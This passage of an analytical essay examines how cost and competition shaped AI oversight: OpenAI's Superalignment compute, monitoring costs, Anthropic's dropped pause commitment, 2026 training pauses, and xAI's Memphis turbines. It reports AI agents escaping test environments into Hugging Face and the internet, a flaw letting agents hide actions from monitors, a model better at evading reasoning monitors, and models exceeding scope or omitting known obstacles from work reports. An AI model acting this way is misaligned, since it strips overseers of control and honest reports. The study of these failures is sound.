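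Uber was testing the car because its software was unfinished, so it could not rely on that software to make the tests safe. As the software improves and the car makes fewer mistakes, its driver is more likely to stop watching, and the remaining mistakes become harder to catch. A company would need to keep checking on its drivers until the car was safe without them.

The reply is weaker for nH Predict. More accurate predictions would leave fewer patients with a badly wrong estimate, and a program that gave a range instead of a single number could show reviewers when to be cautious. But patients would still differ from their predictions, and a target of 1 per cent would still discourage staff from allowing for those differences. UnitedHealth could have set the same target without AI, using a printed table of average stays.

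## What AI companies spend on checking their systems

Uber cut the staff in each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. AI companies face a similar trade-off when they decide how much to spend on checking their models, because the same chips and engineers could be training the next model or serving customers. They seldom publish the figures, but in 2023 OpenAI announced in advance what share of its resources it would devote to this work.

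### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

The words "to date" fixed the amount at 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI bought more chips. OpenAI also said it expected many teams to contribute, which would have let managers count alignment work done elsewhere. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody told the team how to spread the 20 per cent over four years. The source gave three possible readings, and the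 table shows what each would mean if OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

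Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent of the 2023 compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

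In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work. Five sources said the team found it harder to get compute after that, while another said compute had been short from the start. With Sutskever gone, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. He and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the work into its broader research. By August nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

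Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Together, these accounts are good evidence that the team was short of compute. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because ten months in, it would not yet have been behind if it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. But the promise did little to protect the team's budget, since OpenAI could give the team almost nothing for three years and still keep its promise.

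The shortage's effect on any model is harder to determine, because the team studied systems that did not exist yet and nobody knows what its more ambitious experiments would have found. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company would put more emphasis on testing models under development. Managers may have thought this was a better use of chips, and they could have been right. Nothing links the team's lost compute to the sycophantic update of April 2025, which OpenAI could have caught with a cheap test.

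### What companies have disclosed since

Anthropic has said that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent, which was a share of all the compute secured by a certain date. The 6 per cent also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, and one week may not be typical.

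In a draft prospectus for a public share sale, which Reuters saw, Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending. It called the work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive staff and safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If half of that paid for research and the July week was typical, about $270 million of it would have gone to safety work. The research share is a guess, because much of the spending goes to answering customers and outsiders don't know how much.

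### The price of a monitor

Suppose a company runs its AI agents 10 million times in a year, and one run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, for example because an agent breaks into a system it has no permission to use. That makes 1,000 bad runs. A monitor that costs a tenth as much as the agent adds 10 per cent to the bill if it checks every run. Checking a random 1 per cent of runs adds only 0.1 per cent, but leaves about 990 of the bad runs unchecked.

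If a company reads a random 1 per cent of its 10 million runs and finds ten bad ones, the true number of bad runs is probably between 500 and 1,800. This estimate is rough, but it is enough for managers to know they have a problem. Sampling prevents very little, though. If the worst failure happens in only one run, the company has a 1 per cent chance of reading that run.

The company can do better by checking every run with a crude detector and using a careful investigator only on the few runs it flags. Suppose the detector costs 1 per cent as much per run as the agent, and flags 90 per cent of the bad runs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The investigator costs as much per run as the agent. Of the runs it checks, it correctly identifies 95 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones as bad.

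| Method | Added compute | Bad runs found | Runs left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads everything | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monitor reads a random 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Crude detector, then careful investigator | 2% | 855 | 1,855 |

The first two rows assume that the monitor never makes a mistake, which makes it look better than it is. In the third row, more than half of the runs left for people are false alarms. At an hour each, reading them would take one person about a year. If the company left out the investigator to save money, it would need around 55 people to read about 101,000 runs. Spending less on software can therefore raise the wage bill, or lead staff to dismiss alarms without checking them properly because they have too many.

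OpenAI built a staged system like this in summer 2026 and described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. If the monitored work took up 30 per cent of a company's compute, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total.

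List prices suggest why the overhead is so high even when the monitor is a cheaper model. Agents read far more than they write, and a monitor that uses the full context has to read it too. In November 2026 OpenAI charged developers $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written by its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). For the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, it charged $2 per million tokens read. An agent running on Astra that read 10 million tokens and wrote one million would cost $120, ignoring discounts for repeated text. Having Sol read all 11 million tokens would cost $22, or 18 per cent of the agent's cost.

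The amount to check is also growing. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at outside developers' prices, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. If monitoring all of this use added 20 per cent to its cost, the monitoring would cost more than $120 a day for the median researcher and more than $1,400 for each of the heaviest users.

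Stopping a bad run also requires speed. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could still do a lot of damage in an hour, but some of Anthropic's tests ran for much longer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models got into real outside systems because a testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connected. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

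Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of its newest models and its biggest training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In July, agents in cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say it left gaps in its monitoring to save compute, so cost is only a possible explanation.

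Monitoring may also become less effective for the same money. In at least some of OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such monitors to lose most of their value where they matter. However, OpenAI found that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

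### The GPT-5 router

Cost can affect the product as well as the checks on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT stopped asking most users to choose a model. Instead, software called a router sent each question to either a quick model or a slower one that reasoned before answering. OpenAI said the router chose based on the conversation's type and difficulty, any tools it needed and whether the user had asked for careful thought. The router kept learning from data on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct.

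The savings from a router can be large. If a quick answer costs 1 unit and a reasoned one costs 10, sending only the hardest tenth of questions to the reasoning model, instead of all of them, cuts the average cost from 10 units to 1.9. But if the router wrongly sends one in twenty of those hard questions to the quick model, 5,000 hard questions in every million get a quick answer, and most of the people who asked them won't know that a better one was available.

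Many users complained that GPT-5 seemed worse than the models it replaced. Altman said the switching system had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week OpenAI let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had removed automatic switching for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, who would get the fast model unless they chose otherwise.

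The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI built the router to save money at users' expense. Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent after the launch, so for many people the router had meant answers that cost more to produce. OpenAI presented the router as a convenience, and its old menu of models had been confusing. The router's removal in December could be explained by users' dislike of waiting. In September 2025, OpenAI also started using the router as a safeguard, sending some conversations that showed signs of distress to a reasoning model. But the router did take away users' control over how much compute their questions received, until OpenAI restored the choice.

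### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Checking a model properly can also mean delaying it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for avoiding catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if they weren't ready.

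On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, which dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with some outside review.

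The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may make nobody safer, because its rivals carry on, customers move to them, and the most cautious developer loses its influence over the technology. A delay might be expensive. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. At a steady rate, that is growth of about 25 per cent a month, so a company growing at the same rate but one month behind would earn about a fifth less at any given time. The loss from a single late model would be smaller, because customers keep paying for existing models and Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

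The problem with the argument is that a promise to pause is only needed when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has given up firm barriers and will release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. He also credits the earlier versions with achievements including stronger safeguards at Anthropic and similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rivals copied the policy while it still contained a promise to pause, which is some evidence against the idea that one company's restraint has no effect on others.

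The link between commercial pressure and weaker oversight is better documented here than in most of the cases against OpenAI, because Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for dropping the rule. No link to any model's behaviour is documented, and dropping the rule does not show that Anthropic has since released a model that the old policy would have held back.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's change of policy, both companies did stop or delay some of their work.

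| Decision | What came before it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | Its agents break into Hugging Face, and early tests suggest that Astra may be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model uses a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model does poorly in internal tests | Nearly two months until a replacement |
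| Anthropic delays pre-training of a new model | Worries that someone could steal it | More than a month |

During the summer pause, OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, but smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Astra turned out to meet the company's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines as finding unknown security flaws and developing ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI began releasing the model, with extra safeguards, two days after announcing that rating.

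OpenAI wrote that its new security had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. The only outside estimate covers a small part of that cost. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That would have covered two to eight hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which was about $49 million a day in the first half of the year. The delay probably cost OpenAI far more than the investigation did.

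Companies kept competing during the pauses. When OpenAI announced the first one, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its public prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help improve itself.

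### Do companies pay before something goes wrong?

OpenAI has paused training twice, both times after breaches. During the second pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that they found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and that some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The search fitted into an 11-day pause, so a similar one before July might also have found escape routes, though the agents available then may have been less skilled at it.

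The search was not enough on its own and may have missed some weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

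Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a company paying in advance, because it was reportedly meant to prevent a theft rather than respond to one. A theft would put a dangerous tool in the wrong hands, but it would also give a competitor a model that had been very expensive to build, so a company that only wanted to protect its investment might have made the same decision.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of restraint. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. After its sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to block launches over bad behaviour, and seventeen months later it blocked this one before the public had used the model. Commercial interest could explain part of this decision too, since a business won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.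 OpenAI also made the decision within days of the September breach, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing.

The record doesn't show that these companies make sacrifices for safety only after an incident, but it contains no clear case of one making a large sacrifice purely to protect outsiders before anything had gone wrong. Such cases would be hard to find, because a company that delays a model for a week to run more tests may never announce it, while a pause after a break-in makes the news.

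OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company tightened the limits on high-risk cybersecurity requests, even though this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It also lowered the price for developers by 20 per cent.

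GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI disclosed the problem, said it was investigating the cause, and released the model anyway. Unless it publishes how many such omissions would block a launch, outsiders can't tell whether it released GPT-6.2 because the model met a standard or because the company was unwilling to wait longer.

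## xAI's data centres in Memphis

When OpenAI and Anthropic ration compute, they are mostly deciding how to spend their own money. But data centres also impose burdens such as noise and exhaust on people who live nearby. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and its suburbs have been fighting xAI over such problems since soon after the company arrived in 2024 to build the data centres where it trains Grok.

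That June, the city's chamber of commerce unexpectedly announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in Memphis. xAI says it built the first site, Colossus 1, in 122 days. It ran gas turbines there without an air permit, under an exemption that lasted 364 days. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reports that xAI applied to keep 15 turbines, while the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP, said up to 35 were on site.

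The county health department approved the 15 turbines in July 2025, and xAI removed the rest. The NAACP appealed, but Tri-State Defender reports that the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, after a seven-hour hearing. xAI had by then been burning gas in the city for more than a year.

### Turbines on trailers

Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that the grid couldn't supply the second data centre, Colossus 2, as soon as xAI wanted. xAI put the computers in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven and the turbines to power them about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality let xAI run the turbines without an air permit for up to 12 months, according to The Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025). The department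 reasoned that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary".

The first 27 turbines, with a capacity of about 495 megawatts, arrived between August and December 2025. Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reported in July 2026 that regulators' emails showed 59. Gaffney gives the regulators' count for that month as 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the state's largest power plants. The department later let some of the turbines run for another five months because the permanent plant was late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). A "temporary" turbine could therefore run for 17 months.

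Building fast was worth a lot of money. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 1,775 megawatts would bring in $18 billion to $21 billion a year, and waiting a month for a permit would cost about $1.5 billion in sales. xAI may earn far less, because the estimate is for the whole industry and a model in training has no customers yet. But even a tenth of these amounts would give a company a strong reason to start building before it had a permit.

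### The permits and the lawsuit

When a plant needs an air permit, the operator applies, regulators propose pollution limits, and residents can object at a hearing before the plant opens. Mississippi's exemption let xAI start without any of these steps. Officials and a federal court have since made several partly contradictory decisions about the site.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
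| July 2025 | Mississippi's environment department | Turbines on trailers can run without an air permit for up to 12 months |
| January 2026 | US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Such turbines do need permits |
| March 2026 | Mississippi's permit board | xAI may install 41 permanent turbines |
| 19 October 2026 | Federal court | The US government may join the NAACP's lawsuit but can't end it |
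| 30 October 2026 | Federal court | The turbines are not "mobile sources", and the lawsuit can continue |
| November 2026 | Mississippi's permit board | Its own decision of March stands |

Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that a drone with a thermal camera, flown over Southaven after the EPA's ruling, found xAI still running turbines without a permit. State regulators maintained that the turbines did not need a permit because they were on trailers.

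The NAACP sued in April 2026, and in June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that Mississippi was entitled to decide that no permit was required, and that shutting down the turbines would endanger national security. A Pentagon official said the military uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Judge Debra Brown considered these concerns irrelevant to the case. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act".

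xAI itself argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. Brown rejected all three arguments in a 28-page opinion, which The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) describes. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continues. At the end of November the federal government asked for permission to appeal against her refusal to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

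The permit for the 41 permanent turbines went through the ordinary process, with public hearings, but opponents had little success with that either. The board met in the state capital, nearly three hours away, on an election day. The NAACP also objected that the area already fails federal smog standards, so regulators should have required xAI to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere, known as offsets. The neighbours had to appeal to the same board that had approved the plant. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reports that the board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November.

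xAI said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with the permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

### What the neighbours live with

Taylor Logsdon bought a $79,000 house in Colonial Hills, a mixed-income part of Southaven, about 11 years ago. She told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake and that she doesn't think her family could afford to move. Gaffney compares the sound to a plane that takes off and never leaves, and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it.

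About 94 per cent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black, according to Stanciuc. This figure leaves out the Mississippi side of the border, where the turbines are. In a legal complaint that Earthjustice helped to bring, the NAACP makes the more cautious claim that the surrounding population across both states has a much larger share of Black residents than the country as a whole.

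The NAACP first estimated that the original 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 180 tons of fine particles a year. For the larger fleet, it claims more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 400 tons of fine particles. Actual emissions depend on how many turbines run and for how long. Even so, WPLN, a Tennessee radio station, found that the turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas. Many of the turbines have no pollution control equipment.

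In *Study*, Myers (2026) relays a Daily Memphian report that researchers used a NASA satellite to estimate the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions since February 2026. Their estimate averaged about 19 times the level expected under the state permit. This suggests that neighbours have been living with far more pollution than regulators expected when they approved the permanent plant. But the ratio doesn't measure how far xAI exceeded a limit that applied to it, because the permit covers the permanent turbines and xAI has been running temporary ones.

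The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the NAACP's figures. If the permit allows more than about 260 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 19 times that amount would be close to or above the most that the NAACP says the whole fleet could emit. Satellites measure gas in the air, which also comes from traffic and other industry, so researchers have to work out the plant's share. Meters in the turbines' exhaust stacks would give a more reliable figure.

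Wind and distance dilute emissions, so even a large source may not make the air much worse in every neighbourhood. Researchers who modelled the turbines at the first Memphis site estimated that fine particles in two neighbourhoods would rise by about 1 per cent, and that nitrogen dioxide would stay well below the national standard. They relied on the company's reported emissions, and Southaven has since become a much bigger source. The small increase in fine particles would also add to levels that were already above the national limit.

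Nobody has yet counted illnesses caused by the turbines. The best available figure is a forecast for the 41 permanent turbines, published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026). According to the NAACP, the researchers estimated that particle pollution from these turbines would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. Both organisations oppose the plant, and the estimate depends on how the researchers modelled the spread of the particles and what value they put on an early death.

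### What xAI pays and what it doesn't

xAI says it has brought investment, tax revenue and hundreds of jobs to the area. The Independent reported in 2025 that the company was also spending $35 million on an electricity substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant to support the city's utility. When the permit board approved the Southaven plant in March, xAI promised "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership in Mississippi", as the Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported.

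Some of the benefits are easy to verify. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center* (2026) reports that Memphis will spend almost $3.3 million of revenue from Colossus 1 on housing and neighbourhood improvements. The company also offered people near its data centres half-price Starlink satellite internet, and about 2,000 residents of the wider area had signed up by early September. But the city's fund doesn't help Southaven, which is in Mississippi, and cheaper internet doesn't reduce the noise in people's homes.

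The exhaust and noise are externalities, since the neighbours had no part in the decision to build. When engineers train Grok, they can measure whether its answers are right and whether users like them. Those scores would be the same if the electricity came from a dam instead of a turbine without pollution controls. The neighbours may not use Grok, in which case they have no ratings to give or subscriptions to cancel. Air permits were their main form of oversight, and when the state waived the permits, the neighbours had to go to court.

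Making xAI pay for the health damage from its permanent turbines, as economists often suggest for polluters, would compensate the neighbours but hardly delay the project. At Cleanview's rate, a 1,775-megawatt site would take in about $49 million a day, which is more than the highest estimate of those turbines' yearly health damage. Even if xAI earned a tenth as much, it could cover a year's damage with less than ten days' revenue. A permit can do more, because regulators can require pollution controls before the first turbine starts.

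A charge for climate damage would be much higher. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that, according to xAI's own application, the permanent turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. At an illustrative $100 a ton, the charge would be more than $600 million a year. Most of the damage would fall on people who live far from Memphis.

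### Electricity use and the rebound effect

According to Gaffney, data centres use around 4 to 5 per cent of American electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. These totals include data centres that store files or stream video as well as those for AI. If all 69 Southaven turbines ran at full power all year, they would produce about 15.5 terawatt-hours. The United States uses roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, so the site could account for up to 0.4 per cent of the country's electricity, or between 7 and 9 per cent of what American data centres use. That is a lot for one company's site, but Southaven is not typical, since most data centres do not run their own unpermitted turbines.

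A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. Google said this was a 33-fold reduction in a year. The figure excludes the energy used to train the model, and training is the main use of Colossus 2.

Total energy use can rise even as energy use per prompt falls. Suppose people send a billion prompts a day at Google's figure for energy per prompt, and the number of prompts would double in a year even without efficiency gains. Engineers then halve the energy per prompt. Answers become cheaper and faster, so companies add them to more products and the number of prompts triples instead.

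| | Energy per prompt | Prompts a day | Energy a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.24 Wh | 1 billion | 240 MWh |
| Next year, no improvement | 0.24 Wh | 2 billion | 480 MWh |
| Next year, improvement but no extra use | 0.12 Wh | 2 billion | 240 MWh |
| Next year, improvement and extra use | 0.12 Wh | 3 billion | 360 MWh |

Energy use rises by half, from 240 to 360 megawatt-hours, although each prompt needs half as much. The rebound effect is only the part of the rise that happens because efficiency makes prompts cheaper. In this example, people would have used 480 megawatt-hours without the improvement. It should have saved 240 of those, but the extra prompts cancelled half of the saving. A rising total therefore doesn't prove that efficiency backfired. It would have backfired if the number of prompts had passed four billion, or if people had switched to much heavier uses, such as agents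 that work for hours.

At Google's figure for energy per prompt, a billion prompts a day would need only 10 megawatts on average, less than 1 per cent of Southaven's capacity. Neighbours can learn almost nothing from energy per prompt about how many turbines a company will install.

### Would AI inherit the goal of growth?

The rebound effect is part of a wider argument by O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing higher GDP and aim for wellbeing within environmental limits. They argue that today's economy pursues endless growth at the expense of people and nature, so AI developed within it will probably learn to pursue growth too. A superintelligent system with that goal might treat human beings as resources for its own expansion. They conclude that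 aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economy with those values.

O'Neill and colleagues' starting point has some support. Companies gain from expanding, although an economy has no goal in the way a person does, and Southaven illustrates how rapid expansion can affect people living nearby. O'Neill and colleagues also cite reviews that found economic activity remained closely tied to energy and material use. They acknowledge that over 80 per cent of studies present AI's effects on the environment as positive, but object that most of these examine particular uses and neglect effects on the whole economy.

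The claim that AI will inherit the goal of exponential growth is much weaker. They write that "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", but they don't identify a training method that does this. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences, correct solutions and completed tasks, not on GDP. Commercial aims can get into these targets, as when El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, but that experiment doesn't suggest that the models came to value growth.

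AlphaFold is a counterexample to O'Neill and colleagues' argument. They praise it as the kind of specialised tool that AI should be, yet Google DeepMind built it inside one of the companies they accuse of chasing profit and market dominance. A growth-seeking economy may influence which systems companies build, but it doesn't determine what each system pursues.

Their fear of what a growth-seeking superintelligence might do rests on Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible ends up converting everything, including people, into paperclips. That system is dangerous because it pursues one target without limit. A system that maximised a crude measure of happiness could be just as dangerous, even in a society that had given up on growth.

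O'Neill and colleagues partly accept this, because they want AI to satisfice, meaning that it should do well enough on several goals at once instead of maximising one. In outline, a plan is acceptable if

need met ≥ minimum, for every human need

resource used ≤ limit, for every resource

A maximiser would choose a 1,700-megawatt power plant over a 1,000-megawatt one even if the larger plant broke the limit on nitrogen oxides, whereas a satisficer would reject the larger plant however much more power it produced. That is an advantage of satisficing, but the minimums and limits are still proxies. If the system measures air quality only through a monitor, it could meet the limit by moving the monitor to a cleaner street. People would also have to agree on the limits, and state and federal officials in Southaven disagreed about whether a turbine on a trailer needed a permit.

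O'Neill and colleagues also claim that AI would be safer in a post-growth economy, because companies would no longer race each other for profit. That could remove one source of haste, but governments also want powerful AI for military reasons. The Justice Department defended the Southaven turbines on those grounds. O'Neill and colleagues suggest putting AI development under national or international control, although in Southaven the national government wanted the turbines to keep running.

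Their proposal for limits on energy or computing power is easier to defend and doesn't depend on the claim about inherited goals. In the prompt example, a cap of 240 megawatt-hours a day would let people send two billion prompts after the improvement, but not three billion. The cap would prevent the rebound in energy use, though companies might respond by using less computing power to check their models. A national cap also wouldn't protect Colonial Hills if companies used their whole allowance there, so the neighbours would still need local permits to protect them.

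### Pollution or misalignment?

The evidence that xAI's data centres harm third parties is fairly strong. The noise is well documented, and so are large emissions from turbines that ran without permits. The evidence is weaker on how much the exhaust has damaged anyone's health. The court has not yet decided what xAI must do.

Nobody has published evidence that the turbines or their cost changed how Grok behaves. There is no reason to expect that Grok would answer differently if xAI had trained the same model on the same chips at the same time with electricity from the grid. If regulators had insisted on permits first, Grok might have come out later or had less training, but that alone would not have made it more honest or less biased. Electricity costs could affect behaviour if a company saved money by testing less, but xAI's spending in Memphis suggests that it cared more about speed than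 cost. A company that hurries past permits might also hurry past safety tests, in which case haste would explain both the pollution and the faults in the model.

LaCroix nevertheless includes environmental harm in his argument that alignment needs more than technical fixes. His stakeholders include people affected by a system's creation as well as its use, and so include the residents of Southaven. Raji and Dobbe add that those who control a system may build it knowing that it works against the interests of people with less power. Both points are reasons to ask who is harmed by a model's creation and use before calling it beneficial.

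Calling the turbines' exhaust "misalignment" explains nothing more than calling it "pollution" does. The turbines would emit the same gases if the computers stored bank records. The word "externality" already covers harm to people who had no say in it, and air pollution law lets those people sue and lets a judge order controls. A new label might weaken their case if it moved the dispute from regulators with legal powers to AI companies' voluntary safety policies.

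In Southaven, people decided to install the turbines and other people decided not to require permits. The pollution would be a case of AI misalignment if an AI system had made the decisions that caused it. Suppose xAI let a program choose which turbines to run and told it only to keep the computers supplied as cheaply as possible. If the program left the cleaner turbines idle because they cost slightly more, its objective would have left out the harm to neighbours, and engineers could improve its behaviour by adding a limit on exhaust.

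## Attempts to widen who sets the rules and who checks

The families near xAI's turbines could object to the plant but had no vote on it. Most people affected by an AI model have even less say. The company that builds the model usually writes the rules for its behaviour, checks whether it follows them and employs the staff who know most about its faults. Researchers, lawmakers and some companies have tried to spread this power more widely. If social arrangements like these help cause misalignment, changing them should sometimes change how a model behaves.

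### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they used the results to train a model. Their method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a "constitution".

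The participants were 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company didn't track. The sample also excluded anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable, but people who have never heard of chatbots can still be affected by them.

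Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. Each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, insults, nonsense and requests that a new constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

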